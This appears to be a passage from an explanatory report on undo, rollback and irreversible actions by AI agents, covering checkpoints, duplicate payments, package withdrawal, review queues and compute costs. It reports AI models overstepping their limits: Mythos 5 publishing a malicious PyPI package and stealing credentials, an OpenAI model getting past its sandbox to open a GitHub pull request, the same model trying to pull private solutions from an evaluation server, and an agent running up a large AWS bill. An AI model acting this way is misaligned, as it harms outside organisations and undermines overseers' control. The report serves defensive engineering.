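STRATUS assumes that its actions can be undone exactly, so it refuses any command that has no matching undo. It won't delete a namespace, which is a whole group of resources, and it turns a file deletion into a move to a backup volume. It also blocks chained commands and shell scripts, because a program can check a single command but not every script a model might write. A similar rule would probably have stopped the Python script that reportedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that effects outside the platform may need compensation that STRATUS doesn't provide.

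### STRATUS with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with OpenAI's GPT-4o on two benchmarks of simulated cloud failures. They compared the full system with one that stopped after a single attempt and one that tried again without undoing the failed attempt:

| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
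| Undo, then retry | 69.2% | 50.0% |

On AIOpsLab, the agent's first plan worked in two problems. Retrying from wherever the failed attempt had left the system solved one more, and undoing the failed attempt before retrying solved another six. The best competing agent with the same model solved 46.2% of the problems. The full system was also faster, averaging 812 seconds per problem against 1,222 seconds for retrying without undo.

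On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight problems, restarting the failing program cleared the simulated fault, so the agent could succeed without a riskier change. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work in reality, since restarting a program doesn't fix a wrong setting or a broken disk. The agent could easily spot and correct many of its other mistakes on the next attempt.

The evidence is therefore six extra problems on one small benchmark. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a better model would probably get its first plan right more often, so undo would help less. The result still agrees with the AgentRewind experiments, where agents did better when they could return to a clean state than when they had to repair a damaged one.

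### Compensating steps written by a model

Most services have nothing like Kubernetes' stored description, so somebody has to work out a compensating step for each call. In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), the language model writes the saga's compensating actions while it plans the workflow. Suppose an agent organising a workshop books a room, buys the speaker's flight and emails the participants. The compensating steps would be to email a correction, cancel the flight and release the room, in that order. Writing them in advance gives someone a chance to notice that the flight is non-refundable before the agent buys it. But a model that misunderstands a booking service will probably misunderstand its cancellation rules too. Models' unreliable checking of their own work is one of the problems Chang and Geng want to solve, and they use separate agents to validate the plan.

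Kang and colleagues instead have a person list which tools reverse which others and score each pairing from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible). Before the agent acts, their system, POLAR, looks for a sequence of reverse calls. It gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step and refuses the action if that score is below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks, using 18 combinations of six models and three domains. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of them, and an adaptation of SagaLLM's approach raised it in seven. POLAR helped four models with airline bookings, where a mistaken booking can be hard to reverse, but the strongest model's score there fell from 0.660 to 0.541. Perhaps a stronger agent makes fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the refusals block correct actions. The researchers point out that the scores don't measure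 how much harm the refusals prevented.

### A $500 transfer paid twice

Restoring an agent can also make it repeat an action that nobody wanted to undo. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, work through an example:

1. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob.
2. The agent generates a random reference number and sends the transfer. The bank pays Bob and records the number.
3. The agent contacts a service that confirms receipts. Bob controls this service, and it returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent.
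4. The software running the agent restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. Its saved conversation contains no record of the payment.
5. The agent sends $500 again with a new reference number. The bank finds no earlier transfer with that number and pays.

Bob now has $1,000, and each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records. He could have caused the crash on purpose, and could do it again, but an ordinary bug in the service would have the same effect.

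Zheng and colleagues reproduced this by running Claude Code, with the open model Qwen3-32B, against a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without a checkpoint. This is good evidence that the restore causes the duplicate payment. But the researchers placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the trials don't show how often duplicates happen in ordinary use.

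Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks, the software that developers use to build and run agents, and found reports of similar problems in every one. Their table lists at least 45 reports, including repeated emails from CrewAI and repeated charges in the automation tool n8n. Google's documentation for its own framework warns that rewinding doesn't undo outside effects. According to Zheng and colleagues, none of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. It is less clear from the survey how often restoring caused the problems, because some reports concern other faults, such as an undo in Cursor that reverted the work of unrelated agents.

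### Why the bank doesn't recognise the second request

Payment services commonly detect duplicate requests using an identifier that the sender attaches to each one. If the same identifier arrives again, the service returns the earlier result without paying again. This works for an ordinary program that saves the identifier before sending the request and reuses it when it retries.

A restored agent writes the request again from its saved conversation. In the example, that conversation doesn't contain the original identifier, because the agent generated it after the checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues add that rounding differences in the processors can make a language model's output vary between runs, even at its most deterministic setting. The agent might therefore also word the payment description differently.

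Varying output is only part of the problem, because the bank would also fail to recognize a repeated request from any program that generated a new random number after being restored. The identifier should therefore come from something that the restore doesn't change. If the payment tool used Bob's invoice number, both requests would carry the same identifier, and the agent wouldn't need to remember anything. Ordinary code should generate the identifier, since a model might copy it wrongly.

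Sah and colleagues do something similar by computing the identifier from the task, the tool and the contents of the request, so an identical request gets the same identifier even after a restart. But a reworded description would produce a new identifier, and the service would pay again. Conversely, if an agent orders two identical gift cards for two study participants, the service might treat the second order as a duplicate and send only one.

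### Logging outside effects and replaying their results

Zheng and colleagues propose placing ACRFence between the agent and its tools to log every irreversible call. The log would be kept outside the agent's checkpoints, so restoring one wouldn't erase it. When a restored agent makes a call, a small language model would compare it with the log. The model has to distinguish details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, from those that show what the agent intended, such as the amount and the recipient.

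If the restored agent tries to send Bob $500 again, ACRFence returns the bank's recorded reply without contacting the bank. The agent continues as if the transfer had just gone through. If Bob's service crashes it again, the same thing happens on the next attempt, and Bob has still received only $500. If the agent instead tries to send the money to Carol, ACRFence blocks the call and shows the agent the earlier transfer. The agent can go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch of its work.

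Replaying a result changes nothing in the outside world, so the money stays in Bob's account. If the transfer was a mistake, somebody still has to ask for the money back.

Zheng and colleagues haven't implemented ACRFence, so they have no evidence that it works. They acknowledge that the model that compares calls could misjudge one or be deceived. An error could allow a second payment or block a payment the user wanted. For payments, a simple rule based on invoice numbers would probably be more reliable than asking a model what the agent intended.

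### When the confirmation never arrives

A log can return a result only if that result arrived. Sah and colleagues studied what happens when a service carries out a request but the connection fails before the service can confirm it. The agent then can't tell whether the action took place, a problem that can occur even without a restore.

They tested two small open models on 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. When the agent simply resent a failed request, it duplicated an outside effect in 53.33% of trials. Attaching identifiers reduced this only to 45.42%, because just three of the 12 services checked them. Those three produced no duplicates. With simple retries, more capable models also caused duplicates. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 65.62% of trials and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 51.25%.

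How well an agent recovered depended mostly on when the connection failed. Sah and colleagues compared three moments on four of the tasks, using the two commercial models. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent recovered, counting only those where it could do the task when nothing went wrong:

| When the fault occurred | Send again | Send again with an identifier | Check first, then send |
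|---|---|---|---|
| Before the service made any change | 77.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43.1% | 46.0% | 75.0% |

If nothing has changed yet, sending the request again is harmless. If the service has finished the change, checking first helps because the agent can see that the work is done. Interruptions partway through were the hardest to recover from, and checking let the agent recover in only one of the four tasks. In that task, the agent found that a new version of a cloud service was already running, so it just switched the traffic over. In another, a leftover lock file blocked Git, and knowing about the problem didn't give the agent a way to repair it.

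In a further experiment, Sah and colleagues made all 12 services detect duplicate requests. The commercial models then caused no duplicates and recovered in 97.2% of trials, up from 33.2%. Most of the remaining failures came from empty or invalid replies by the model. This is a strong result, but the services were simulated. Because the retries largely repeated the original request, the experiment also doesn't show that duplicate detection would catch a request that a restored agent had written differently.

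A laboratory can't add duplicate detection to somebody else's service, but it can prefer services that have it. With other services, the agent's tool should check whether the first request went through before sending it again. Some services can take a minute to list a new payment, so an immediate check may find nothing and lead the tool to pay twice. If the tool can't determine whether the first request went through, it should stop and report that, even if the agent's task may be left unfinished.

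### Resuming an agent after a crash

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested what five agent frameworks do with completed work when they resume an interrupted run. The main tests used fixed scripts without a language model, so a model's rewriting couldn't explain any repetition. No two frameworks behaved alike:

- LangGraph didn't repeat completed tasks after a pause for human input, but it did after Khan killed the process.
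- CrewAI repeated finished steps after restoring a checkpoint, although its documentation claims that it doesn't.
- LlamaIndex Workflows repeats the work that comes before a pause, and its documentation tells developers to make that work safe to repeat.

A developer who moves an agent from one framework to another could therefore introduce duplicate payments without changing the agent's instructions. Ordinary duplicate detection should catch a request that the framework repeats exactly, but it may miss one that the model writes again, so a team needs to test both cases.

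Khan also had several processes resume the same paused run at once, as might happen if a server retries a request that seems to have failed. Nearly every process carried out the pending action, and in 36 of 40 test conditions all of them did. Khan's fix for LangGraph, which developers have to turn on, lets the first process claim the resume in a shared record and blocks the others before they start any work. Khan has also built a log of completed effects that sits beneath the framework, much as Zheng and colleagues proposed. Approvals need the same protection, since one that the agent has used must stay used after a restore.

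Even if nothing runs twice, undoing a step may be wrong because other work now depends on it. If an agent reserves time on a microscope and a colleague then ships samples for that session, the agent could still cancel the reservation with a single call, but the samples would be on their way to a laboratory with no session booked. *DART* (2026) argues that saved states aren't enough when later commitments must be preserved, and that the system also needs a rule for when it may roll back. DART looks for a point the agent can return to without contradicting those commitments, and it allowed no unsafe rollbacks in its tests.

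## Publishing and sending information

Cancelling a booking or refunding a payment at least corrects the service's own records. Information is harder to take back because other people have copies on their machines and remember what they read. Disclosure therefore fails the third condition for exact restoration, that nobody outside has seen the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a backup doesn't help either, because it replaces lost data and the team still has its data after a disclosure.

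Some information can be made useless after it leaks. The team can change a leaked password so that the old one no longer works, but nobody can change a study participant's diagnosis or make a competitor forget an unpublished method.

### Withdrawing a package from PyPI

PyPI is the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. It has three ways to withdraw a package, which PyPI's *Common questions* and PyPI's *Yanking* describe:

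| | Yanking | Quarantine | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A whole release | A release or a whole project | A file, a release or a whole project |
| Can people still install it? | Yes, if they ask for that exact version | No | No |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Yes | Yes, PyPI's administrators | No |
| Copies already downloaded | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Yanking suits a release that is merely broken. Installers skip it unless a project requires that exact version, so existing projects keep working. Yanking doesn't help if a file contains a password, because people can still download the file. In the forum discussion of *PEP 763*, a proposal to limit deletions on PyPI, one participant gave leaked credentials and personal data as reasons to delete a release instead of yanking it.

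An agent that deletes a PyPI package to undo its own upload can make things worse, because the deletion is irreversible. PyPI never accepts the same filename twice, so a corrected file needs a new version number. Deleting a whole project also frees its name for anyone to register. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) warns that someone could then publish a malicious package under the old name.

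*PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) lists cases where people deleted more than they meant to or broke other people's software. In July 2022 the maintainer of `atomicwrites` deleted the project to get rid of its "critical" label, without realising that this would also delete every past release. Administrators restored it by hand, but PyPI no longer allows this. Woodruff and Challande proposed allowing most deletions only within 72 hours of an upload, but withdrew the proposal in September 2025 after discussion made clear that a PEP was probably the wrong way to change PyPI's policy. Many other registries are already stricter. Java's Maven Central doesn't let users delete anything, so an agent that published participants' names there would need the administrators' help to take them down.

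The agent may also lack the authority to withdraw what it published. On PyPI, a project's maintainers can upload releases, but only its owners can delete them. Giving an agent the maintainer role is otherwise sensible, but the team then needs an owner who can respond quickly. Even the owner has no control over mirrors, which are copies of the registry run by other organisations.

### GitHub, preprints, model weights and email

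On GitHub, other users can fork a public repository, which gives them a linked copy under their own account. These forks stay public even if the owner deletes the original or makes it private. GitHub may also keep serving a deleted commit through a surviving fork to anyone who has the commit's identifier. Deleting a private repository also removes its private forks, so deletion is far more effective before publication than after. A pull request proposes a change to somebody else's repository. The person who opened it can close it, but the page stays readable unless GitHub's support staff delete it.

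Authors can take back a submission to the preprint server arXiv until arXiv announces it, usually within a few days. After that, withdrawing a paper adds a new version with a notice explaining the withdrawal, and readers can still download the earlier versions. Keeping those versions available is good for the scientific record, but it can harm a patient whom the paper's appendix identifies.

Released model weights are files that people can run without contacting the publisher. A laboratory can switch off a model that it offers only through its own servers, but once it has released the weights, it can only stop further downloads from its own page. People who already have the files can train the model further and publish the result. When Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers in 2023, somebody put them on a file-sharing network about a week later.

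Gmail's "undo send" works by holding a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it. Once the message reaches an outside address, the sender can only ask the recipient to delete it. Calendar invitations have the same problem. Michael Chen's *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* describes an agent that puts a candidate's confidential salary in the description of an interview invitation. The agent can cancel the invitation, but the candidate has already read it.

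### A package that ran on 15 systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations during security tests. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the test instructions stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the access on. In one test, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, which it treated as part of the exercise.

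The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into its systems.

Removing the package stopped new installations, but it didn't reverse the effects of code that had already run or remove the access the model had gained through the credentials. The company can replace the credentials, which compensates for part of the theft, but someone still has to work out what the model read while they were valid. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached at first had noticed anything.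 Anthropic also gave PyPI the technical indicators, but it didn't say in its account who ran the other 14 systems.

The model's own judgement was no protection. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet connection were real. It then concluded that the environment was simulated, partly because the system clock gave the year as 2026. An agent with that conclusion in its context would presumably rate every action as reversible, because a simulation can be restarted, so something outside the agent has to decide what it may publish or send.

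### A pull request behind six records

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a milder case. OpenAI had given an internal model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate towards the end of training. It then followed the contest's instructions to open a pull request on GitHub, getting around restrictions that should have kept it inside its sandbox.

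OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but several participants had already seen the method and used it. Six successive record submissions, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite the pull request. One came from another agent, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. It had read the pull request and used the idea.

Even if GitHub had deleted the page, the method would still be in those six submissions. Little harm seems to have followed, and the other contestants gained a useful technique, but OpenAI could no longer choose when or whether to publish it. If OpenAI had meant to keep the method secret, the loss would have been just as permanent and much more harmful.

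Afterwards, OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it. These measures may prevent future disclosures, but they don't undo the one that already happened.

### Web requests that carry private data

An agent can also disclose information without publishing or sending anything in the usual sense. Suppose the training script crashes and the agent pastes the error message into a search engine. The message includes a file path with a participant's name in it. Each web request delivers its text to the site's operator, whose server may log it, even though fetching a page changes nothing on it and many tools label it read-only. Discarding the sandbox afterward does not remove any log entry.

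Requests can reveal sensitive information even when they contain no personal data. Twenty searches about one rare enzyme would reveal to the search company what a laboratory is working on. Michael Chen mentions that queries can leak intent, though he still lets an agent search without review. Meeting titles and file names can also leak information. Some approval gates therefore become stricter about outgoing requests once an agent has read private data.

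The team can seldom delete such a request afterwards, because it usually has no account with the receiving site. It is easier to keep the request internal by downloading documentation and software packages in advance and letting the agent search the local copies. These copies will be slightly out of date, which rarely matters for a manual but would matter for a literature search.

### A test set that the agent has seen

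Researchers keep some data out of a model's development so that they can estimate how well the model will do on new data. This held-out test set loses its value when information from it influences the model. Here the information leaks to the people and agents doing the research rather than to outsiders.

Erasing an agent's memory can make a test set unseen again, depending on what the agent did after looking. If it opened the file, read forty questions and did nothing else, cutting its conversation back to before it opened the file should be enough. Human researchers can't forget what they have read on demand. The transcript also has to stay out of any later training data, or the questions could end up in a future model's weights.

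Usually the agent has already made choices. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly. It scores them all on the same 1,000 test questions and keeps the best. Chance alone spreads each score around 80% with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 1.26 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If the 20 errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so the agent reports roughly 82.4% for a model whose true accuracy is 80%. The real inflation would be smaller, because versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Deleting the agent's memory of all 20 scores doesn't remove this inflation, because the chosen model is still the one that happened to suit those 1,000 questions, and scoring it on them again gives the same 82.4%.

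To make the test set unseen again, the team would have to undo everything that depended on the scores. They would have to discard all 20 versions, restore the code, notes and conversation to their state before the first test, and reverse any decision by a colleague who saw the results. They would also have to delete the note about what failed. Such a note made agents more successful after a rollback in the AgentRewind experiments, but here it would leak information about the test set.

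A complete reset can still leave the score inflated if the team chooses when to do it. Suppose the team resets the agent after every disappointing test score and stops at the first good one. No run uses knowledge of the test set, but the team selects among runs by their test scores, which inflates the result just as the agent's choice did. The laboratory should therefore record every use of the test set in a log that rollbacks cannot change, and report the number of uses with the score.

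According to OpenAI, its long-horizon model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to recover them from the evaluation server. If it had copied one, its score would have reflected the copying. Resetting the run would fix that only if somebody noticed and no copied code survived in the run's files.

A fresh test set can make up for a used one, but collecting one takes work. It takes less work to keep the data on a server that the agent can't read. The server accepts a finished model, returns a score and stops after a fixed number of submissions. With a limit of one submission, the agent in the example would have had to choose among its 20 versions using other data, so the choice wouldn't have inflated its score.

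### Delay as a substitute for undo

PyPI removed the malicious package within about an hour and OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but both acted too late. A takedown has to happen before anyone reads the material, and some readers are programs that watch for new uploads. Holding the material back before release is much easier. The team can delete or correct a draft that nobody outside has seen, which counts as exact restoration.

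npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, has had such a delay since May 2026. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a queue in which an uploaded package waits until a human maintainer approves it with a second login factor. Until then nobody can install it. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that maintainers can approve a package only after a malware scan has finished. An automated job, or an agent, can thus prepare a release without being able to complete it.

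PyPI doesn't yet have an equivalent. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, every upload there is final as soon as the file arrives. A proposal called PEP 694 would let a publisher upload files into a session, preview the result at a private address and then publish everything at once. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) treats these previews as not yet standardised. Until PyPI supports this, a team can have its agent build the package and leave the upload to a person.

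A queue at the registry works only if the publisher has to use it. Mythos 5 registered its own PyPI account, so a setting on the laboratory's account would have made no difference. The laboratory also needs to control the network, so that an agent's uploads can leave only through the queue.

An agent can likewise push code to a private repository, and a person decides when to make it public. Making the repository public also publishes its history, including any password that someone committed and later removed. It is safer to copy the reviewed files into a new repository with a single commit and publish that.

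An embargo sets a date before which nobody may publish. It works well inside one organisation but is weaker if outsiders already have the material, because it then depends on them keeping a promise. Anthropic said it would release a lightly redacted record of the PyPI run within a week and hold back the other records to protect the organisations affected.

### Michael Chen's draft queue

Michael Chen proposes applying the same delay to almost everything an agent sends. A program between the agent and services such as Gmail and Slack sorts each action into one of three groups. Read requests go through at once. Emails, chat messages, calendar events and edits to shared documents wait as drafts until a reviewer has looked at the batch. Purchases, permanent deletions and messages to people outside the organisation each need explicit approval.

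Chen's main example is an agent that helps with recruiting. In one session it reads 15 emails and prepares 8 replies, 3 interview appointments, 5 changes to candidates' records and a message to the hiring manager. These 17 items wait for review together, while the agent's request to delete a withdrawn candidate's file waits separately. By Chen's own rule, the 8 replies should probably wait separately too, since the candidates are outsiders. The recruiter would then have nine separate decisions instead of one.

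A draft also has to stay hidden from its audience. Gmail keeps drafts private, but colleagues can immediately see a tentative event on a shared calendar or a suggested edit in a shared document. These forms of draft protect against a wrong change but do little to prevent a leak. For services without private drafts, the program itself would have to store the request and send it after approval. Chen acknowledges that this means separate engineering work for each service. He hasn't built the system, and his figures are estimates.

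### What the delay costs

The most obvious drawback of reviewing messages before they are sent is delay. In Chen's example, the agent drafts an email at two o'clock and the reviewer approves it at three. That delay is harmless for most messages but unacceptable in an emergency. Delays add up when each message depends on the last reply. If the agent needs four exchanges with a data owner, and the reviewer opens the queue twice a day, an afternoon's correspondence takes two days. The reviewer could avoid this by approving the purpose and recipient once and letting the agent write freely to that person, but then nobody would check the individual messages.

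Reviewing also takes people time. Chen estimates three to five minutes for the 17 recruiting items, or 11 to 18 seconds each. That is long enough to spot a reply addressed to the wrong candidate but far too short to find one participant's name in a table of 400 rows, so a dataset or a trained model needs its own thorough review. Chen also warns that reviewers may approve a large batch without checking it properly after seeing many harmless ones, and that three messages that each look innocent can together reveal something confidential.

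npm treats each approval in a batch as independent and doesn't roll back the successful ones if others fail. If the agent has prepared two packages and the first needs the new version of the second, a reviewer could publish the first and see the second fail. Users would then install a package that can't run. The reviewer should publish the second package on its own, then the first once the second is available.

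The least familiar problem with holding an email for review is that the agent's record of what it has done can be wrong. If the program reports a held email as sent, the agent may write a follow-up that refers to it, and the recipient may get the follow-up first. The agent may also wait for an answer to a question that nobody has received. Chen considers either telling the agent that the message is pending or letting it continue as if the message had gone out and sorting out the differences later. Telling it seems clearly better, because an agent with a false record will build later work on it, and if the reviewer then rejects the message, somebody has to find everything that depended on it.

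Even with an accurate record, the agent's tools need to account for messages held for review. After a lost connection, an agent should check whether its email went out. If it searches only the sent folder, it will find nothing and may write the email again, leaving the reviewer with two copies to approve. The check has to search the queue of held messages too. Saving an agent checkpoint with each held message would also help. If the reviewer rejects the message, the team can then return the agent's files and conversation to the moment before it wrote the message, and give it the reviewer's reason.

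## Spending compute, money and laboratory materials

Holding an email in a queue for review delays it by an hour. A training job costs money from the moment it starts, even if its results are held back. The team can discard the files the job writes, but it can't recover the processor hours, money or days the job used.

Zhai and colleagues leave tokens and time out of the state that a rollback restores, but they do count lost work in the price of changing course:

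$$\text{AdaptCost} = C_{comp} + C_{waste}$$

$C_{comp}$ is the cost of the compensating actions and $C_{waste}$ is the cost of the steps the agent has to abandon. Nearly all the cost of a mistaken email is compensation, while nearly all the cost of a cancelled training job is waste, because cancelling takes one free command. Their experiments measure waste by counting steps. That works for simulated bookings but would be misleading in a laboratory, where one step might read a file and the next might occupy hundreds of processors for three days.

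### What cancelling a job recovers

Suppose the new learning-rate schedule does well on the small model, and the team lets the agent train a large one on 512 processors for 72 hours. At $2.50 per processor-hour, the run costs

$$512 \times 72 \times \$2.50 = \$92{,}160,$$

or $1,280 an hour. If the team rents by the hour and cancels after six hours, it avoids the remaining $84,480 but gets back none of the $7,680 it has already spent.

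The price of $2.50 an hour is realistic, though some customers pay twice as much. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used 3 million processor-hours to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infrastructure experts valued that time at $4 million to $15 million, or $1.33 to $5 an hour. At $2.50, the investigation would have cost about 80 times as much as the example run. Saving a snapshot beforehand takes far less compute, about 11 milliseconds in Dong and colleagues' DeltaBox.

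If the team has reserved the processors, cancelling the run may not save even the cost of the remaining hours. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out machines through reservations called Capacity Blocks, each for up to 64 machines. A block of 64 machines with eight Nvidia H100 processors each would provide the 512 processors in the example. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, the customer pays the reservation fee up front, and in August 2026 the rate in most US regions was $5.191 per H100-hour. At that rate, the example run would cost $191,361. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* states that "Capacity Block cancellations aren't allowed", so if an agent reserves the wrong week, the team still pays for it.

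A team that stops a faulty job six hours into such a block saves no money, but it can use the other 66 hours if another job is ready. Idle hours can't be used later. AWS starts shutting the machines down at 11:00 UTC on the block's last day, so a run that has lost six hours to a fault can't simply finish six hours late. The team has to extend the block, if it can, or save the model's state and finish elsewhere.

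AWS is more lenient with another kind of reservation, which customers can book up to 120 days ahead. Customers can cancel these reservations but may be charged, depending on when they cancel, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Future-dated Capacity Reservations Now Supports Cancellation* (2026). If a charge applies, AWS shows a quote and cancels only after the customer accepts it. Few other compensating actions come with a known price, although the price would be more useful to an agent before booking.

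### Refunds for mistaken use

ConductAtlas' *AWS Customer Agreement*, a page that tracks changes to the contract, quotes a clause requiring customers to pay the applicable fees "for use of the Service Offerings". A job that an agent starts by mistake still counts as use. Customers sometimes get refunds, but usually because the provider's staff agree to them.

In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a student describes fine-tuning a model overnight on Google Cloud, expecting to pay perhaps $150 to $200. The bill was £11,550, which Google's support staff reduced to £2,887.72 with a goodwill credit. The budget alerts had not stopped the job, and the warning email arrived several hours after the student had found the charge.

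A credit like this compensates the customer but does not recover the processor hours, and in this case Google bore most of the cost. A laboratory that runs its own machines has no provider to refund it.

### An agent's $6,531.30 network scan

In May 2026 an agent ran up a large bill while trying to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet engineering. According to Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), the agent first contacted the group to ask the administrators to register it, because its instructions prevented it from writing code in Git repositories. Its user had also given it a key to an AWS account. The agent was barred from edits that Git could easily have reversed, but InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that it had full access to AWS, where every hour cost money.

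The agent decided it needed five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and other services, to scan at 20 gigabits per second. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, creating another copy of everything each time. Members of the hobby network estimated that a server costing $5 a month would have been enough. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later agreed to accept $1,894.

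An agent that spends money in response to what strangers send it can lose more than its own mistakes would cost. Lan Tian also describes participants trying to waste the agent's AWS traffic, which AWS charges for.

The operator found out from the card because AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours. Over 24 hours, the 512-processor job would cost $30,720. AWS's activity log records a machine's launch within minutes, so an alert on launches would arrive much sooner than an alert on spending.

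### Resuming a training run from a saved state

A team cannot practically reverse a training step to remove what the model learned from a bad batch of data. It can load a training checkpoint from before the fault, which restores the model exactly, but it then has to spend compute rerunning the later steps. Besides the model's parameters, the checkpoint needs the running averages that most training methods use to determine the size of each update, and a record of which data the job has already used.

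Suppose the agent saves a checkpoint every two hours and the team inspects the run every six. At hour 31 the job starts reading a corrupted data file. The team finds the problem at the hour 36 inspection and returns to the checkpoint from hour 30. This keeps $38,400 of training. The six hours after the checkpoint cost $7,680, and repeating them costs another $7,680. The finished model takes 78 hours of processor time instead of 72 and costs $99,840.

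If a team finds a fault in an old model, the hours spent training it again may also cost considerably more than the first ones. AWS's pricing page includes an example from March 2025, when reserved H100s in Ohio cost $3.933 an hour. By August 2026, the price there had risen by about a third.

Some faults look just as bad but cost far less to fix. If the script evaluates the model on its training data, the reported accuracy is wrong but the model may be fine. The team can correct the script and evaluate the saved model again for a few dollars, unless somebody used the wrong scores to decide how to train it.

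A checkpoint can't recover a missed deadline. If the run was due to finish at noon and a conference stopped accepting papers at five, repeating six hours of work delays the result until six, and more money can't help after the deadline. A colleague whose job was next in the queue also starts six hours late, and the agent's bill doesn't include her lost time.

### Inspecting the run every six hours

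Regular inspection limits how much a fault can cost, provided that someone can see the fault when they look. The table assumes a checkpoint every two hours and an inspection every six:

| Fault begins | Fault becomes visible | Hours to pay for again | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Hour 6 | 6 | $7,680 |
| Hour 31 | Hour 36 | 6 | $7,680 |
| Hour 11 | Hour 72 | 62 | $79,360 |
| At the start | Hour 72 | 72 | $92,160 |

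If a fault always shows at the next inspection, it can lose at most six hours of work, or $7,680. Faults that begin at random times would lose four hours on average, or $5,120. Inspecting every three hours would lower the maximum only to four hours, because the checkpoints would still be two hours apart, and someone would have to do the inspections, including at night.

The team can also start with fewer processors. A trial on eight of them for six hours costs $120 and would probably reveal a crash, a missing file or a learning rate that makes training diverge. It would miss faults that appear only when hundreds of processors work together. The $120 can't be recovered, but spending it may prevent a much larger loss.

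The last row of the table is the hard case. Suppose the training data accidentally includes the questions from the final test. The training curves will look normal at all twelve inspections, and the model may even seem unusually good. Scoring it on the test set every six hours wouldn't help, and would make the test set less reliable for the final evaluation. Validation data, which researchers set aside for this kind of checking, can reveal many problems, but not one that it shares with the test set.

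Inspection also fails when nobody does it. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* relays a case that the Financial Times first reported. Amazon used Anthropic's Claude model to match author records to products in its store. The job ran 860% over budget, which implies an original budget of about $190,000, and nobody noticed for five months. The deployment then failed. The article doesn't describe the system as an agent, but an agent could easily start a similar job. The Next Web points out that faulty ordinary code tends to crash, while a badly configured model job can keep running and adding charges.

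### Epoch's $300 limit on open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a September 2026 benchmark from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, gave five models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved mathematics problems. An attempt ended when the model wrote a proof or disproof that a checking program accepted, spent $300, or had worked for 72 hours. A model could therefore spend at most $20,400 on the whole set.

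OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems within the limit, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. The amount spent partway through an attempt gave little idea of whether it would succeed, because the cost of disproving the same problem ranged from $47 to $271 across Astra's repeated attempts.

The limit also prevented some successes. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra proved two more problems for $363 and $617, and disproved another for $1,384. In total, its attempts cost more than $220,000 and solved five problems. A lower limit reduces the loss on a failed attempt, but a team that stops every attempt at $300 won't learn which ones would have succeeded with a larger budget.

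The limit went wrong because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's program calculated spending at those of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra cost about twice as much, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom put the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, close to what the limit was meant to allow, but their figures for individual attempts imply a total of about $37,000.

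Adamczewski and Bloom salvaged the results by recalculating the cost of every attempt at the true prices and counting only solutions that had cost $300 or less. This excluded a third solution, a $405 disproof that the accidental overspending had paid for. The correction is imperfect because the tool that showed the agent its remaining budget also used the wrong prices. When the agent had really spent $300, the tool showed about $140 left, and the agent might have worked differently with the right figure. They judged this acceptable, since the alternative was to discard the run. That would have recovered no money, and they would have had to pay for a second run to get a clean result.

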